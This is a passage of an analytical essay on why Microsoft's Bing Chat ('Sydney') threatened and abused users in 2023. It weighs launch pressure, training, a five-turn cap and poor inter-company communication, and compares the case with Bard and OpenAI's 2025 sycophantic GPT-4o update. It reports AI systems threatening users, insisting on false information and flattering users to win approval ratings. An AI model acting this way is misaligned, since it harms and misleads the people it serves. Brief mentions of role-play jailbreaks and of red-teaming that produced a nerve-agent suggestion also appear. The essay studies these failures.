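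When ChatGPT launched, the public had never used anything like it. People soon got it to invent facts, and to break its rules by asking it to play a character, but it very rarely threatened anyone. A curious public was therefore not enough to produce behavior like Sydney's. ChatGPT might have been more polite because its model was weaker, not because of its training, but the release of GPT-4 makes that less likely. Microsoft said Bing's testers had used "an early version of this powerful model", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). The later version was at least as capable and much more polite.

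OpenAI admitted that GPT-4 still had a tendency to "double-down on incorrect information" at launch. Bing Chat had done the same in the Avatar exchange, while also abusing the user. In its extra months, OpenAI seems to have reduced the abuse much more than the insistence on false information.

Bard is the best test of what launch pressure does by itself. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. In December 2022, after the "code red", Jen Gennai told the group that reviewed new products that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100 per cent, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

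Google then asked its staff to try Bard. One employee called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February someone posted a note asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the note. Gennai said she had passed the analysis of Bard's risks to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had checked Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

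Google faced the same competitive pressure, had much clearer internal warnings than Microsoft has been shown to have had, and also released a faulty chatbot. But Bard's known faults were bad information, not hostility. Pressure made Google more willing to release a faulty product, but the kind of fault depended on the product. The technology writer Loukides (2023) argued in *Sydney and the Bard* that a search engine may return irrelevant or incorrect results, but must not try to persuade people that those results are correct or abuse them for challenging it. That is a fair rule for search results, but it doesn't show that Bing Chat was the more dangerous of the two, since a diver who trusts bad advice may drown, which is a worse harm than being insulted by a chatbot the user can close.

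Several differences make these comparisons unreliable. Google and OpenAI released their products a month after Sydney made the news, so they had good reason to check for the same fault. Bing Chat also had a live search engine and a different system prompt from ChatGPT's. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, so an earlier public release had helped shape the finished model. The six launches refute simple theories, such as that competition always produces threats or that a stronger model must be hostile, but they are too few and differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition.

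### The same model without a race

Even if ChatGPT had attracted little interest and Google had announced nothing, Microsoft would still have had OpenAI's model, a small share of a very profitable market and a chief executive who had wanted the model in Bing since the summer. The Decoder judged that the company had "almost nothing to lose and a lot to gain", because expensive AI answers would hurt Google's profits more than its own, an advantage that did not depend on any deadline.

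Without competition from Bard, Microsoft would apparently have kept to its plan to launch Bing Chat in late February, about two weeks later than it did. That date was still before OpenAI had finished its own version of GPT-4. Without ChatGPT as well, Microsoft might have taken months.

Extra time would have helped only a little if Microsoft had spent it repeating its existing tests. Its simulated users played attackers who tried to get harmful content out of the chatbot. Another thousand requests for forbidden content may never reveal a fault that appears when someone corrects the chatbot about a date.

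A delay could also have helped even if nobody at Microsoft had discovered the problem. By mid-March, OpenAI had a refined GPT-4 ready for the public. If Microsoft had launched in April with that version, it might have avoided most of the hostility. This assumes that Microsoft would have replaced the early model and that its own fine-tuning would not have undone OpenAI's refinements.

The failure would have been less likely without a race, mainly because OpenAI would have had more time for training. But it could still have happened. Before ChatGPT existed, and without a rival's launch to prompt it, Microsoft gave Indian users an early GPT-4 without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board.

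### The same race with a fully trained model

Now suppose that competition was just as intense, but that on 7 February Microsoft had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March. Bing Chat would probably still have given some wrong dates and defended them, but judging by how that model behaved in ChatGPT, it would have threatened far fewer people. Of the three changes considered here, this one would have improved the chatbot's behaviour the most.

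It would not have removed every cause, since the search engine, the hidden rules and Microsoft's own fine-tuning would have stayed the same. Copilot's cruel replies in 2024 show that a later model in the same product could go wrong too.

The supposition that Microsoft had the refined model in early February is also hard to separate from the race, because OpenAI would have had to work faster or start sooner. In practice, waiting for a fully trained model would have delayed the launch by about five weeks.

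With hindsight, Microsoft had time to wait for OpenAI to release GPT-4 on 14 March. Google did not open Bard to the public until 21 March, so Microsoft would still have been a week ahead, provided that Google kept to the same date. But in February Google was promising Bard within weeks, and Microsoft could not know how many. Bing would also have lost its advantage over ChatGPT by waiting, because both would have received GPT-4 on the same day.

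Semafor cites Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, who argued that it is hopeless to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require, and concluded that only new laws could regulate AI. His argument applies to a long delay in a market where the first company keeps the customers. It applies less well to search, where by Microsoft's own figures a five-week delay would have cost at most about $190 million for each percentage point of the market, although the company's leaders may have believed much more was at stake.

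### The same launch with a five-turn cap

Microsoft limited chats to five turns on 17 February, ten days after the launch. It could have set that limit at launch without a new model or a delay. Kevin Roose would then have had to start a new chat before he reached the chatbot's "shadow self", and long before it declared its love for him. The limit would also have cut short the argument about Avatar.

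The cap would have prevented the long, escalating exchanges that made Sydney famous, but failures that came within a few messages would have remained, such as the conversation about Bing Chat's memory and the threat to Marvin von Hagen. A patient user could also have started one short conversation after another. Still, there would have been fewer nasty exchanges, and they might have embarrassed Microsoft for a week without causing a scandal.

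One possible reason there was no cap on 7 February is that nobody in charge knew long conversations were risky. Mikhail Parakhin's admission that his team had only recently discovered the drift supports this. But the information existed in the complaints from India, which Windows Central describes as being about a chatbot that went "loopy after long conversations". A product manager who had read them would have had reason to consider a limit.

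Another possible reason is that a chatbot limited to five turns would have looked less impressive next to ChatGPT, which had no such limit. Microsoft may also have wanted to see what people would do in long conversations, though it could have allowed those for a few thousand volunteers and capped everyone else's.

The timing favours ignorance as the main reason. Competition was no weaker on 17 February than on 7 February, yet Microsoft imposed a strict limit once its executives had read the transcripts. If competition had ruled out a limit, it should have done so on both dates. However, bad publicity had also made it more damaging to leave the chatbot unlimited, and a limit introduced after the first enthusiastic reviews does less harm to a product than one the reviewers have to write about. Competitive pressure may therefore have discouraged Microsoft from looking for reasons to set a limit,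 even though it did not stop the company from setting one after newspapers had reported those reasons.

### What the companies did not pass on

This ignorance needs explaining, because people in and around the two companies collectively knew a good deal. The support agent had a user's complaint but didn't recognise the product. OpenAI's staff knew that the model needed more training and expected bizarre replies without it. Microsoft's engineers controlled the system prompt and could have changed it in an afternoon. Together, the complaints and OpenAI's advice made a strong case for testing how the chatbot handled an argument, but there is no evidence that anyone considered them together.

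The two companies were guarded with each other, which made this less likely. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI kept most Microsoft employees away from the inner workings of its technology. Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the Indian test at the time, according to Madhyamam. Microsoft also seems to have had trouble working out later what it had done. In 2024 it denied Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the test, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted, and then withdrew the denial. Microsoft had to investigate which model its users had been given 18 months earlier, so it was badly placed to connect their complaints with that model.

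The testers were also looking for other problems. OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to early versions of GPT-4. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told the Financial Times that he had used it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent (*OpenAI’s red team*, 2023). OpenAI lists twelve areas of risk that it explored, including weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, disinformation and effects on the economy. Harassing language came under harmful content, but none of the areas was specifically about a chatbot that becomes hostile to a user who corrects it.

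These priorities were sensible. A recipe for a nerve agent is far worse than an insult, and a company with limited time should look for it first. But a chemist testing the model is unlikely to argue with it at length about what year it is. OpenAI also recruited some experts in how people interact with computers, who might have tried this, although it doesn't report that they found such a problem. In March 2023, after Bing Chat's failures, OpenAI advised developers to consider how changes in a model's tone or "perceived personality" might affect users.

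Poor communication explains some things that the race and the training don't. It fits Tay, where there was no race. It also explains how complaints could sit on Microsoft's own forum for eleven weeks before the launch, and why Microsoft added an easy limit only after journalists had shown the need for it. It can't explain Sydney's character, and it wasn't entirely separate from launch pressure, since Microsoft had cut the ethics team to move faster.

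Google's experience also shows that good communication guarantees little. Thousands of its employees saw the plea not to launch Bard, and the reviewers' concerns reached senior leaders, who released it anyway. If every complaint about Sydney had reached Satya Nadella, he might have done the same. But he would then have had to choose between launching with a known fault and delaying the launch, or at least shortening conversations. Microsoft's quick response on 17 February suggests that he would have accepted shorter conversations.

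### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in April 2025

If newness was a large part of the trouble, failures of this kind should have become rarer as companies gained experience. But in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update made it flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then.

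OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of an update the company later withdrew. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

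The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI combined several signals to score the model's replies. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

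OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in what the company called "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests checked for it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company chose to trust the favourable figures over its testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

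By 2025, chat training was no longer new enough to excuse the failure. OpenAI had been training ChatGPT with human feedback for more than two years and had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Only the combination of signals was new. The case therefore weakens the idea that training is at some point complete and the model is safe from then on. RLHF had probably helped to make GPT-4 less hostile than Sydney, but training that rewards what people like can also make a model too agreeable, and each update brings that risk again.

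There is little evidence of launch pressure here. OpenAI's account mentions no rival or deadline, although a company has little reason to volunteer either. According to the Sun Journal, three people said that before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, members of the safety team felt pushed to hurry through tests for catastrophic harms to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. But that launch was a separate decision a year before the April update, and nobody has reported that OpenAI shortened its tests of the update.

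The two failures most clearly share a gap in testing. Microsoft and OpenAI both concentrated on people who wanted to misuse a chatbot and missed what it would do to everyone else. Microsoft's fault was easier to find in one respect. Ratings are a poor way to detect flattery, because people enjoy it, but someone a chatbot has just insulted is likely to press the thumbs-down button. Microsoft reported that 71 per cent of the ratings in Bing's first week were positive, but the useful information was in the other 29 per cent.

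OpenAI could also restore a version of GPT-4o that people already used and mostly liked. Microsoft's earlier Sydney models were much weaker, so withdrawing the new one would have meant giving up the product it had just announced. Microsoft restricted the chatbot instead. To that extent, Bing Chat's newness made its failure harder to repair as well as harder to foresee.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also planned to test some models with volunteers before general release. If Microsoft had had a similar rule for stopping launches, one tester's report that Sydney had called someone "irrelevant and doomed" could have delayed the release, however well the chatbot scored on average.
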